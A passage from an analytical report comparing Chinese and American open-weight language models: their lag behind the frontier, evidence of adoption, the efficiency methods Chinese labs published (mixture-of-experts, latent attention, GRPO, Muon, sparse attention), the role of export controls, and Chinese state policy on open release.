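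| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days | Raschka |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days | Raschka |

### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods, for early scaling, reasoning and agents. They find that in each period, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the closed model that began it. By the time open models catch up, closed developers have usually released a better model, so the finding measures how quickly others copy a breakthrough rather than how far open models trail the newest closed model.

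In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on the Intelligence Index and found that the lag would reach zero on about 3 December. He did not believe this result, and when he repeated the calculation on 18 separate tests, the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka still measured a lag of 93 days on a related index from the same company. Raschka's figures show no steady decline either. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only a week closer to the frontier at its release than Llama 3.1 had been at its own release more than two years earlier. On this measure, Chinese developers have replaced Meta close behind the frontier but have not come much nearer to it.

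The gap between the best open model and the leading model varies much more when measured in points than in months. In Mozilla's September figures, the best open model was three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index. By late October new American releases had widened the gap to 12 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro cut it back to three. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the model's score as 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By 4 December the gap was 11 to 12 points again, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). A single figure can therefore make the gap look small or large, depending on the week it was measured.

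Old scores on the Intelligence Index are also a poor guide to progress, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests. GPT-5.5 scored 60 in April, more than the newer Opus 5.5 scored in October. Raschka therefore used the company's Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led that index with 368 points, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 and Ergo with 323. K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 to 93 days because 29 days had passed since Moonshot released the weights. Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind, about three months more than K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese one. Raschka counted only publicly available models, and a laboratory may have reached the same scores earlier with an unreleased model.

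## Who uses Chinese and American open models, and how well can we tell?

Chinese models lead American ones on most public measures of open-model use, but each measure covers only part of that use. The developer of a closed model can count every request, but people who download an open-weight model can run it without telling anyone. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence such as downloads, derivative models, traffic through OpenRouter and scientific papers.

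### Downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks downloads of about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face from November 2023. Hugging Face supplied past figures for the leading developers, and Lambert and Brand have recorded every model's total daily since July 2025. They assign each model to the country where its developer is headquartered. Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million.

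Alibaba's Qwen models account for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, or about 82 per cent, and the smallest of them are the most popular. American models do better among larger models. On 23 May 2026, an American model had the most downloads in four of the seven size classes that Lambert and Brand use.

| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Country | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | China | 108 million |
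| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | China | 207 million |
| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | US | 152 million |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | US | 68 million |
| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | US | 22 million |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | US | 38 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | China | 25 million |

Older models have had more time to collect downloads, and small ones always collect more than large ones. Lambert and Brand correct for both with a Relative Adoption Metric:

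RAM = D / C₁₀

D is a model's downloads a given number of days after its release, and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count among leading models of similar size at the same age. A model that scores above 1 has more downloads than the tenth-ranked one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days, one of the best results for any large model, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout the period checked. An American company can therefore still win users with an open model, although few had released competitive ones.

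Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. Hugging Face counts a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files, so automated software tests and bots inflate the totals, especially for small models. A company that copies a model to its own servers may add only one download, however many customers it serves. Some users get models from other sites, such as China's ModelScope. Lambert and Brand accept these limits but argue that other evidence of use shows the same trend as downloads.

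Hugging Face (2026) reported in its March review of open-source AI that Chinese models had received 41 per cent of downloads over the past year, more than any other country's. *The ATOM Report* gives a higher Chinese share, 56 per cent of all downloads since November 2023, largely because Lambert and Brand count only prominent language models from known organisations. Hugging Face also hosts image models, search tools and many models uploaded by individuals. An earlier study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face looked only at new models and found a much smaller Chinese lead. Chinese models had 17 per cent and American ones 15.8 per cent, according to a Financial Times report quoted in VC Cafe's *Why Open Source AI From China Is Eating Silicon Valley’s Lunch* (2025).

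Others have since repeated the 41 per cent figure as if it were new. Xinhua gave it for the year to July 2026, and two committees of the US House of Representatives gave it in November for the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Both probably took it from the March review.

### Derivative models

Making a derivative takes some effort, so it is better evidence of a developer's deliberate choice of model than a download is. People who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can name the model they started from. Lambert and Brand count the derivatives of the models they track, excluding those with five or fewer downloads and those that are only copies converted to run on a personal computer.

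Chinese models accounted for 10 per cent of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70 per cent by February 2026, when nearly all of those derivatives came from Qwen. Meta's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 per cent. Qwen first became the most popular base for new derivatives in June 2024, more than a year before it passed Llama in cumulative downloads, although spam uploads distorted the June figures.

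The totals depend on what counts as a derivative. Hugging Face lists more than 113,000 for Qwen, or more than 200,000 counting every model tagged Qwen. Many of these have hardly any users, since about half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads. But companies usually keep the models they adapt for their own business private. The display manufacturer BOE, for example, could use its factory model constantly without adding to the count.

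### Tokens processed

The number of tokens a model processes is a closer measure of actual use. OpenRouter publishes this number for the traffic it handles. In August 2026, eight of its ten most-used models had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla. On 3 August, DeepSeek took first place by number of requests, which Google had held for 51 weeks.

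Chinese models still led in the autumn. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. Of the top nine models, six were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, while three were American and processed 19 trillion. The Chinese share of all tokens was therefore at least 53 per cent. The sixfold lead over American models may not hold for the whole platform, because lower-ranked models processed the other 80 trillion tokens and the published ranking does not break these down by country. The October version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash alone handled 31 per cent of all traffic. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was the only American open-weight model in the top nine.

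OpenRouter's figures leave out developers' own APIs, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run themselves. *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (TBPN Digest, 2026) put its share of the world's tokens at only 1 to 2 per cent, though this is a rough estimate. Its customers are also not typical of AI users. It clearly attracts people who want to switch between models, and someone who uses only Claude or ChatGPT has little need of it. News reports often ignore these limits. *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (Shah, 2025), for example, presented a share from a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as a share of all use worldwide.

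Counting tokens also favours cheap models. SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* compares DeepSeek V3.2, at $0.42 per million output tokens, with a version of Claude Opus at $75. At those prices, the same money buys about 179 times as many output tokens from DeepSeek. American models do much better when OpenRouter ranks them by spending. Customers spend more on writing software than on any other kind of task the platform lists. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 per cent of that money, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 per cent (陈, 2026, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*). Mozilla estimates that open models from all countries account for about a third of AI use but only 4 per cent of revenue.

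### Why downloads and tokens disagree

An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose a software company runs 100 automated tests of its product a day, and each test downloads the smallest Qwen3 model again and has it process 500 tokens. A cloud host downloads Kimi K3 once and uses it to process 10 billion tokens a day for customers, with a tenth of those tokens going through OpenRouter. After 30 days, the totals would be as follows.

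| Measure | Software tests, small Qwen model | Cloud host, Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face | 3,000 | 1 |
| Tokens processed | 1.5 million | 300 billion |
| Tokens counted by OpenRouter | 0 | 30 billion |

The cloud host does 200,000 times as much work with one download as the software company does with 3,000. OpenRouter's figures reflect usage more accurately than download counts do, but they still omit nine-tenths of the host's traffic.

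Real models show the same pattern. Meta's Llama had the second-highest cumulative downloads of any family in March 2026, at 476 million. Yet its share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter had fallen from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to nothing by August, according to Lambert and Brand, who had data only for the ten most-used open models each month. Old software and automated tests may keep downloading Llama long after developers have stopped choosing it for new products. By contrast, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash had 27.2 per cent of open-model tokens on OpenRouter within about a month of its release in December 2025, without a matching rise in downloads.

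### Scientific papers and use by country

None of these measures shows where a model's users are. *The ATOM Report* sorts models by the developer's country, so it cannot show how much of the Chinese lead comes from people in China. Scientific papers are more helpful because they list their authors' institutions.

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models. Dunivin then used software to separate papers that used a model in their research from those that only mentioned one, and to exclude statements about using a chatbot to help write the paper. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Many of them compare several model families, so using a family does not mean the researchers preferred it. Dunivin therefore looked separately at papers that used only one family.

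In the first half of 2026, Qwen appeared in 22.0 per cent of these single-family papers. OpenAI's GPT models appeared in 44.2 per cent, down from 80.9 per cent in 2023. Llama appeared in 8.6 per cent, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss appeared in only 0.7 per cent despite its many downloads.

Most demand for Chinese models came from researchers with links to China. Dunivin estimated the shares among papers that used only one model family, adjusting for other differences between the papers.

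| Authors' institutions, 2026 | Used a Chinese open model | Used another open model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one in China | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Outside China, researchers who chose an open model were about twice as likely to choose a non-Chinese one as a Chinese one. This is the best evidence that the download figures overstate how far Chinese models have spread abroad. But the software that detected use was right only about 89 per cent of the time in tests, and papers often appear months after the experiments they describe. Academics also choose models for different reasons than companies do, and a company that pays for billions of tokens a month will care more about price.

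Hugging Face likewise found that people mostly use models from their own region, partly because these handle local languages better. Surveys cover open models more broadly but do not separate out Chinese ones. In a developer survey for Mozilla, 89 per cent of respondents in Greater China and East Asia used open models, compared with 70 per cent in Western Europe, according to UC Today's *Mozilla Report*. Across all regions, half of the developers used both open and closed models, and open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach a finished product. Mozilla reports results for eight regions, none of them in Africa, although Chinese diplomats promote open models in developing countries.

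Some use will never appear in public statistics. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the House committees found a Chinese military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection.

### American companies and their customers

American companies on OpenRouter have moved quickly to Chinese models. According to CNBC figures that Park cites, Chinese models processed 4.5 per cent of these companies' tokens in the first half of 2025 and at least 30 per cent in every week from 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46 per cent. Fortune (2026) reported that the share had reached a record 58 per cent by mid-July. OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, whom SUFE quotes, says American companies use Chinese models especially often for agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. Agents use many tokens,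 so low prices matter more to the companies that run them.

The change looks much smaller in the spending records of American businesses that use Ramp, a financial technology company. In July 2026, 6.1 per cent of the businesses that paid for AI paid a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5 per cent in January, according to a second article in Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated. Ramp's and OpenRouter's figures can both be right, because OpenRouter's customers are the sort of companies that shop around. Some of the 6.1 per cent will have been using American open models.

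Neither source would detect a company that runs a Chinese model on servers it already rents. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party examined three companies that use Chinese models in their products or operations. They opened the investigation in April 2026, obtained documents and briefings from all three, and published their findings on 20 November.

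Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Airbnb told the House committees investigating it that it had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so even a complete record of Alibaba's sales would not reveal this use.

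DoorDash, the food delivery company, has also paid Chinese developers nothing. It told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs. That count could represent as little as $125,000 in total spending. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately, IANS reported. This ability to switch weakens the chairmen's warning that American companies are becoming dependent on Chinese AI, at least in DoorDash's case.

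Anysphere, the company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. Customers saw only Anysphere's brand until an independent developer identified the underlying model. Most Airbnb guests who write to customer support are probably also using a Chinese model without knowing it. One of the committees' recommendations is a list of components for AI products, so that buyers could trace the models inside them.

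None of the companies immediately answered Smalley's questions for *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The three cases prove that large American businesses use Chinese models for everyday work, but not how common this is. The committees chose companies they already had reason to suspect, at least in Airbnb's case, and Bot Mutiny notes that the committees called their examples "illustrative, not exhaustive".

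### Do 80 per cent of American start-ups use Chinese models?

In August 2025 The Economist quoted Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as saying there was an 80 per cent chance that start-ups pitching to the firm were using a Chinese open model. Readers naturally but mistakenly took him to mean four in five of all the start-ups that pitched. The claim became popular, and VC Cafe was still repeating it in November.

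Casado later explained that the 80 per cent applied only to start-ups that used open models, which were 20 to 30 per cent of the total. CIW News' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* worked out what this meant for all the start-ups that pitched:

0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, and 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24.

The corrected share is therefore 16 to 24 per cent. This is still one investor's estimate for companies that approached one firm, and a start-up could count as a user even if it did most of its work with a closed American model. OpenRouter's figures for the same period also make the original claim hard to believe, since Chinese models processed less than 5 per cent of American companies' tokens on a platform that favours open models.

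The true share has probably risen since, as Chinese models have improved and start-ups have looked for ways to cut costs. In WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, Eugene Cheah, whose company sells access to open models, compared the choice between American and Chinese models to one between a Ferrari and a Honda. Many start-ups are content with the cheaper option. However, nobody has published a representative survey of American start-ups that would measure the share reliably.

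## Which efficiency methods have Chinese laboratories published, and who else uses them?

Chinese models are cheap partly because their developers have found ways to train and run them with less computing power. The developers describe many of these methods in technical reports and often publish working code, so their American competitors can use them too.

### Mixture-of-experts in DeepSeek-V3

A language model is a stack of layers, and an ordinary model uses every weight in every layer to process each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and in all but the first three it replaces the largest block of weights with 257 smaller blocks, called experts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, one shared expert processes every token, while the model scores the other 256, picks the best eight and adds up their outputs, with higher-scoring experts counting for more. As a result, V3 uses only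 about 5.5 per cent of its 671 billion weights on any one token.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token. Llama 3.1 405B needs 2,448 billion because it uses all its parameters for every token, although it has fewer than V3. V3's design reduces computation but not memory use, because the servers must still hold every expert.

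If the model sends most tokens to a few favourite experts, the chips holding those experts become a bottleneck and the neglected experts learn little. Developers used to add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but the penalty also changes the weights and can make the model's predictions worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert an adjustable bias, b, and the model picks the eight experts with the highest values of

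s + b,

where s is the expert's score for the token. After each training step, the software slightly lowers b for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. Suppose expert A scores 0.60 and expert B scores 0.58, and they are competing for the last place. If A has been overloaded and its bias has fallen to −0.03, its total is 0.57 and the token goes to B. The model still uses B's original score of 0.58 to weight its output, so the bias affects only the choice of experts.

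DeepSeek's researchers tested this on small models in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). In one comparison, the busiest expert received 94 per cent more tokens than average with the penalty but less than 3 per cent more with the bias, and prediction quality hardly changed. V3 also keeps a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

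### Multi-head latent attention

A model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text when it predicts the next token. For each earlier token it calculates a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information the token contributes to them. Attention has many heads working in parallel, each with its own keys and values. The model stores all of these in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them. In a long conversation, fetching the cache from memory can take longer than the calculations themselves.

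V3 has 128 heads, each of size 128. Counting both keys and values, ordinary attention would store

2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers

for each token in each layer. V3 instead multiplies the token's internal representation by a learned matrix to produce a list of 512 numbers, from which other learned matrices can recover the keys and values for all the heads. It stores this list and another 64 numbers that carry the token's position. The total is 576 numbers, about one fifty-seventh of 32,768.

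At two bytes per number, V3's 61 layers need about 70 kilobytes of cache per token, compared with 4 megabytes for ordinary attention. The cache for a text of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 400. An H800 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the ordinary cache would fill five chips and leave no room on them for the model's weights.

Comparing V3 with ordinary attention overstates its advantage over other large models, because most of them already used a design that needs less memory. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, groups of heads share the same keys and values, an idea that Google researchers developed. Zhao and colleagues report a cache of 516 kilobytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B and 328 for Qwen2.5 72B. V3's cache is about seven times smaller than Llama's and nearly five times smaller than Qwen's.

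### GRPO

DeepSeek first described group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a year before using it to train R1. Developers had mostly relied on PPO, an OpenAI method that trains a second model to predict how much reward an answer will earn, then reinforces answers that do better than predicted. The second model is usually about as large as the first, so it takes a lot of memory and computation.

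GRPO does without the second model and instead compares a group of answers to the same question with one another. If answer i earns a reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which two are correct and earn 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, though the method limits how much one update can change the model. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

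Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In a group of eight answers, a single correct answer has an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 for each correct answer when four are correct.

GRPO also averages over the tokens in each answer, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, and some of that growth may have come from the formula rather than from more careful reasoning. *OR Else* (2026) describes a later variant, Dr. GRPO, that corrects a bias towards longer answers and uses fewer tokens.

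### 8-bit training

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers take half the memory and chips can multiply them faster, but they are so coarse that rounding errors can ruin a long training run. If one very large number sets the scale for a whole matrix, many small ones round to zero. DeepSeek therefore gave each block of 128 by 128 weights its own scale and added up the products at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss of accuracy stayed below 0.25 per cent. Nvidia already offered software for 8-bit training, but Zhao and colleagues know of no large open model trained with 8-bit numbers before V3.

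### Moonshot's work on Muon

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Most developers use AdamW, which adjusts the size of the change separately for each weight. Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan and collaborators published in 2024, treats a whole matrix of weights at once. A change to a matrix combines many separate directions, and a few strong ones usually dominate. Muon gives all of them roughly equal strength, so the model also learns from the weak ones. It does this by repeatedly replacing each strength σ with

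aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵.

DeepSeek's version begins with eight rounds in which a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. But the same values turn a strength of 1 into 0.70, so the strengths never settle. DeepSeek therefore uses a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5 for two final rounds, which take 0.70 to 0.97 and then to 1.00.

Jordan had developed Muon on small models. Moonshot AI found that larger models also needed weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, and a correction to keep updates the same size across parts of the model. It also wrote a version that runs across many chips. In its tests, Muon matched AdamW with about 52 per cent of the training computation.

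Other researchers have found both similar and much smaller savings. *Muon* (2025), which tested the optimiser on models with latent attention and a mixture of experts, found that it needed 48 to 52 per cent of the computation AdamW did. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed only 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon outperformed AdamW in every comparison on equal amounts of data, but AdamW trained the language models in less time because Muon's extra calculations took up more than half of the training time.

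That test used Muon's standard code, and better software can remove most of the delay. When NVIDIA trained Kimi K2 on 256 of its newest chips, the useful work on the model ran only about 2 per cent slower with Muon than with AdamW. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to luck, because the training software of the time happened to store data in a way that suited Muon. Kimi's many small experts also helped, because Muon's extra calculations require less computation on small matrices. A company with a different model design therefore cannot count on halving its training costs.

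### Sparse attention and other advances in DeepSeek-V4

In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. DeepSeek's V3.2 introduced a form of sparse attention in 2025, in which a small component quickly scores all the earlier tokens and passes only a fixed number of them to the full calculation.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that compresses the text before making this selection. In some layers, it merges the cache entries for each small group of tokens into one, then picks the most relevant merged entries. For example, with groups of four and a limit of 1,000, the model would shrink a text of one million tokens to 250,000 entries and read 1,000 of them. Other layers compress the text much more heavily and read every merged entry. Both kinds of layer also read the most recent tokens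 uncompressed, since these usually matter most.

DeepSeek estimates that, in a text of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation V3.2 needs for each new token and 10 per cent of the cache, even though V4-Pro uses more parameters per token. It uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, or about 3 per cent, for each token. It also stores most of its experts' weights as 4-bit numbers, half the size of V3's.

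V4 also changes how information passes between layers. Normally each layer adds its output to a single stream of numbers that runs through the whole model. An earlier design called hyper-connections splits this into several parallel streams and mixes them at each layer. DeepSeek found that training such a model often became unstable. If each mixing step made the signal 10 per cent stronger, it would grow about 300-fold over 60 layers. V4 prevents this by requiring the mixing matrix to have no negative entries and every row and column to add up to one. The software rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times, to produce a matrix that mixes the streams without amplifying them.

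In post-training, DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate all of them.

### Origins and adoption

All of these methods build on earlier work, much of it Western. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that the French company Mistral used a mixture of experts in its Mixtral model before DeepSeek's V3. But they consider DeepSeek's version, which has many small experts and some shared ones, particularly effective.

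| Method | Earlier work | Chinese contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | Mixtral and others | DeepSeek: balancing by bias |
| Latent attention | Google's shared keys and values | DeepSeek: one compressed list for all heads |
| GRPO | OpenAI's PPO | DeepSeek: comparison within a group instead of a second model |
| 8-bit training | Nvidia's software | DeepSeek: separate scales for small blocks |
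| Sparse attention | Fixed windows of recent tokens, as in Longformer | DeepSeek: learned selection and compression |
| Muon | Jordan and collaborators | Moonshot: changes for large models |

Chinese laboratories have quickly adopted one another's improvements. DeepSeek trained most of V4 with Muon and followed Moonshot's approach to weight decay and update size. Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, according to PyTorch, the organisation behind a widely used AI programming toolkit. Like DeepSeek's models, Moonshot's Kimi models have many small experts. Huawei has adapted its hardware to these designs, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) analyses how well the company's servers suit DeepSeek's models.

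Borrowed methods sometimes need changes. Moonshot added a safeguard called QK-Clip to Muon, which shrinks certain weights when attention scores grow too large. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another mixture-of-experts model, states that QK-Clip shrank one shared set of weights faster than training could restore it. DeepSeek left QK-Clip out of V4, which controls the scores in another way.

American companies use some of this work too. Nvidia has built Muon into its software for training large models and measured its speed on Kimi K2 and Qwen3. Cursor's Composer 2 inherited Moonshot's design along with the weights of Kimi K2.5. Meta's Llama 3.1 used all its parameters for every token, while Llama 4, released three months after R1, used experts, as *LIMINAL* (2025) notes in comparing it with V3. Meta may have taken the idea from DeepSeek, but it could equally have come from Mixtral or older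 research. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the designs of their main models, so outsiders cannot tell how many Chinese methods they use.

Chinese companies also adopt ideas from American ones. DeepSeek partly credits OpenAI for a technique in V4 that lets an attention head ignore the earlier text almost entirely when none of it is relevant.

### How far did chip controls cause this work?

The best evidence that American export rules shaped these methods comes from DeepSeek's own engineers. To comply with the rules, Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips in the same server, cutting their speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. Zhao and colleagues explain how DeepSeek designed V3 around this limit. DeepSeek avoided a common way of splitting calculations across chips because it needs fast links. It also spread the model's experts across eight servers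 but allowed each token to use experts on no more than four of them. Links between servers were about four times slower than those inside one, so the limit kept each token from crossing the slow links more than four times. The network could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

These are adaptations to a particular chip, and DeepSeek dropped the limit on servers in V4. The export controls are a much weaker explanation for the methods that other developers find most useful. Latent attention and mixture-of-experts designs save money for anyone who runs a large model. Zhao and colleagues justify latent attention by noting that models' need for memory is growing far faster than the supply of high-speed memory, which is also a problem for American companies. Muon came from the United States, where no export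 controls applied.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted papers on saving computation, such as by compressing models, and found that China's output rose relative to America's after the controls of October 2022. However, they compared numbers of papers rather than shares of each country's research, so general growth in Chinese AI research could have produced the same result. ChatGPT also appeared the month after the controls and gave researchers everywhere a new reason to make large language models cheaper.

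In the same study, Jin and colleagues examined how often developers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub around four American policy announcements. Weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project among developers counted as Chinese and by 0.012 among those counted as American. But they inferred location from the time of day and assigned all activity up to hour 17 to China. GitHub records events in universal time, so this rule would also count most of Europe's working day as Chinese. They present their findings as associations, not as proof that the controls caused either change.

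The export controls probably pushed Chinese laboratories to work harder on efficiency and certainly shaped parts of V3. Without the controls, DeepSeek would still have had good reason to develop latent attention and GRPO, and could have used both on a larger cluster. American companies can also benefit from any extra efficiency the controls produced, by applying the published methods with far more chips.

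## Why do the Chinese state and Chinese companies favour open release?

Chinese companies publish their models' weights mainly to attract customers, investors and engineers, which a little-known firm with few chips would otherwise struggle to do. They do this even though it gives competitors with far more chips free use of their work. The Chinese government wants AI to spread through industry at home without depending on American suppliers, and it wants influence abroad. These aims fit together well, but companies began publishing weights for their own reasons before the state made open models part of its diplomacy.

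### What companies gain from free weights

A developer that offers a model only through its own API needs enough chips to answer every request. If demand jumps, it must turn customers away or take chips from training its next model. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the chip shortage makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve users and train new models at the same time. Once a company publishes the weights, cloud providers and users with their own servers supply much of the computing power, so the developer reaches people it could not have served itself.

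Webster adds that the attention DeepSeek received showed other start-ups how open release could help them find money and staff. MiniMax, for example, which former engineers from the surveillance company SenseTime founded in 2021, became known partly through its widely downloaded models. It raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its shares doubled on the first day of trading, according to *Two Loops*, a paper by Luong (2026) for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. MiniMax's popular video models also attracted investors, so open weights explain only part of its success. Meinhardt and colleagues report that open release also helps researchers gain credibility with foreign peers, and that many researchers believe wider access leads to faster progress.

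Alibaba has the most obvious commercial reason for open release, because it is China's leading cloud provider. A company that begins with a free Qwen model may later rent Alibaba's servers to run it. Alibaba markets Qwen as an "AI operating system" for businesses and names HP and AstraZeneca among its clients. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business, so they work with other companies' clouds or help customers install models on the customers' own machines. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies in China had adopted versions of DeepSeek's models. Chinese state media reported that DeepSeek's engineers were getting feedback from these installations.

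Chinese companies also lose less by giving up licence fees than American companies would because, as Luong notes, Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software. Once several companies give away good models, others have difficulty charging for similar ones. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but the company released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. *People's Daily* takes the official line that openness need not reduce profits, because companies can still charge for cloud services, agents and customised models, but it gives no profit figures to support this.

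### State policy from 2017 to 2026

The government's interest in open source is much older than language models. In the early 2000s the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched Red Flag Linux, a state-funded project to replace Microsoft Windows, because officials wanted software that no foreign supplier controlled.

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, made "Open-Source and Open" one of four basic principles for developing AI. DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), a translation published by Stanford University, shows that the principle covered sharing between universities and companies, and between civilian and military researchers. Another of the four principles left the choice of technology largely to companies. The State Council could not have had open-weight language models in mind, because Google researchers had only just published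 the design those models depend on, as Webster notes.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in July 2025, was more specific. It called for cross-border open-source communities, shared technical documentation and safety guidelines. But it supported the free flow only of "non-sensitive technology resources", which would allow Beijing to hold back a model it considered dangerous. The plan does not mention model weights.

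The State Council followed in August with its "AI Plus" opinions, a programme for using AI throughout the economy and public services. *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), a translation by CSET at Georgetown University, highlights the programme's emphasis on a flourishing open-source ecosystem. The State Council wanted that ecosystem to have "international influence", and it encouraged universities to consider open-source work alongside publications when judging academics. Officials later set the goal of a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem in guidance on manufacturing, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*.

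Luong, working from a draft, reports that the 15th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2026, continued this support. The draft also called for research on agents and robots, and for using AI in valuable practical settings so that developers could improve it. On 17 July 2026, China's planning commission and other departments published another plan encouraging countries to build open-source AI communities together, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

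### Xi Jinping's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi spoke the same day at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", according to the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). He also called for AI to be "secure and controllable" and always under human control, and said that governments must constantly improve their measures "to forestall loss of control".

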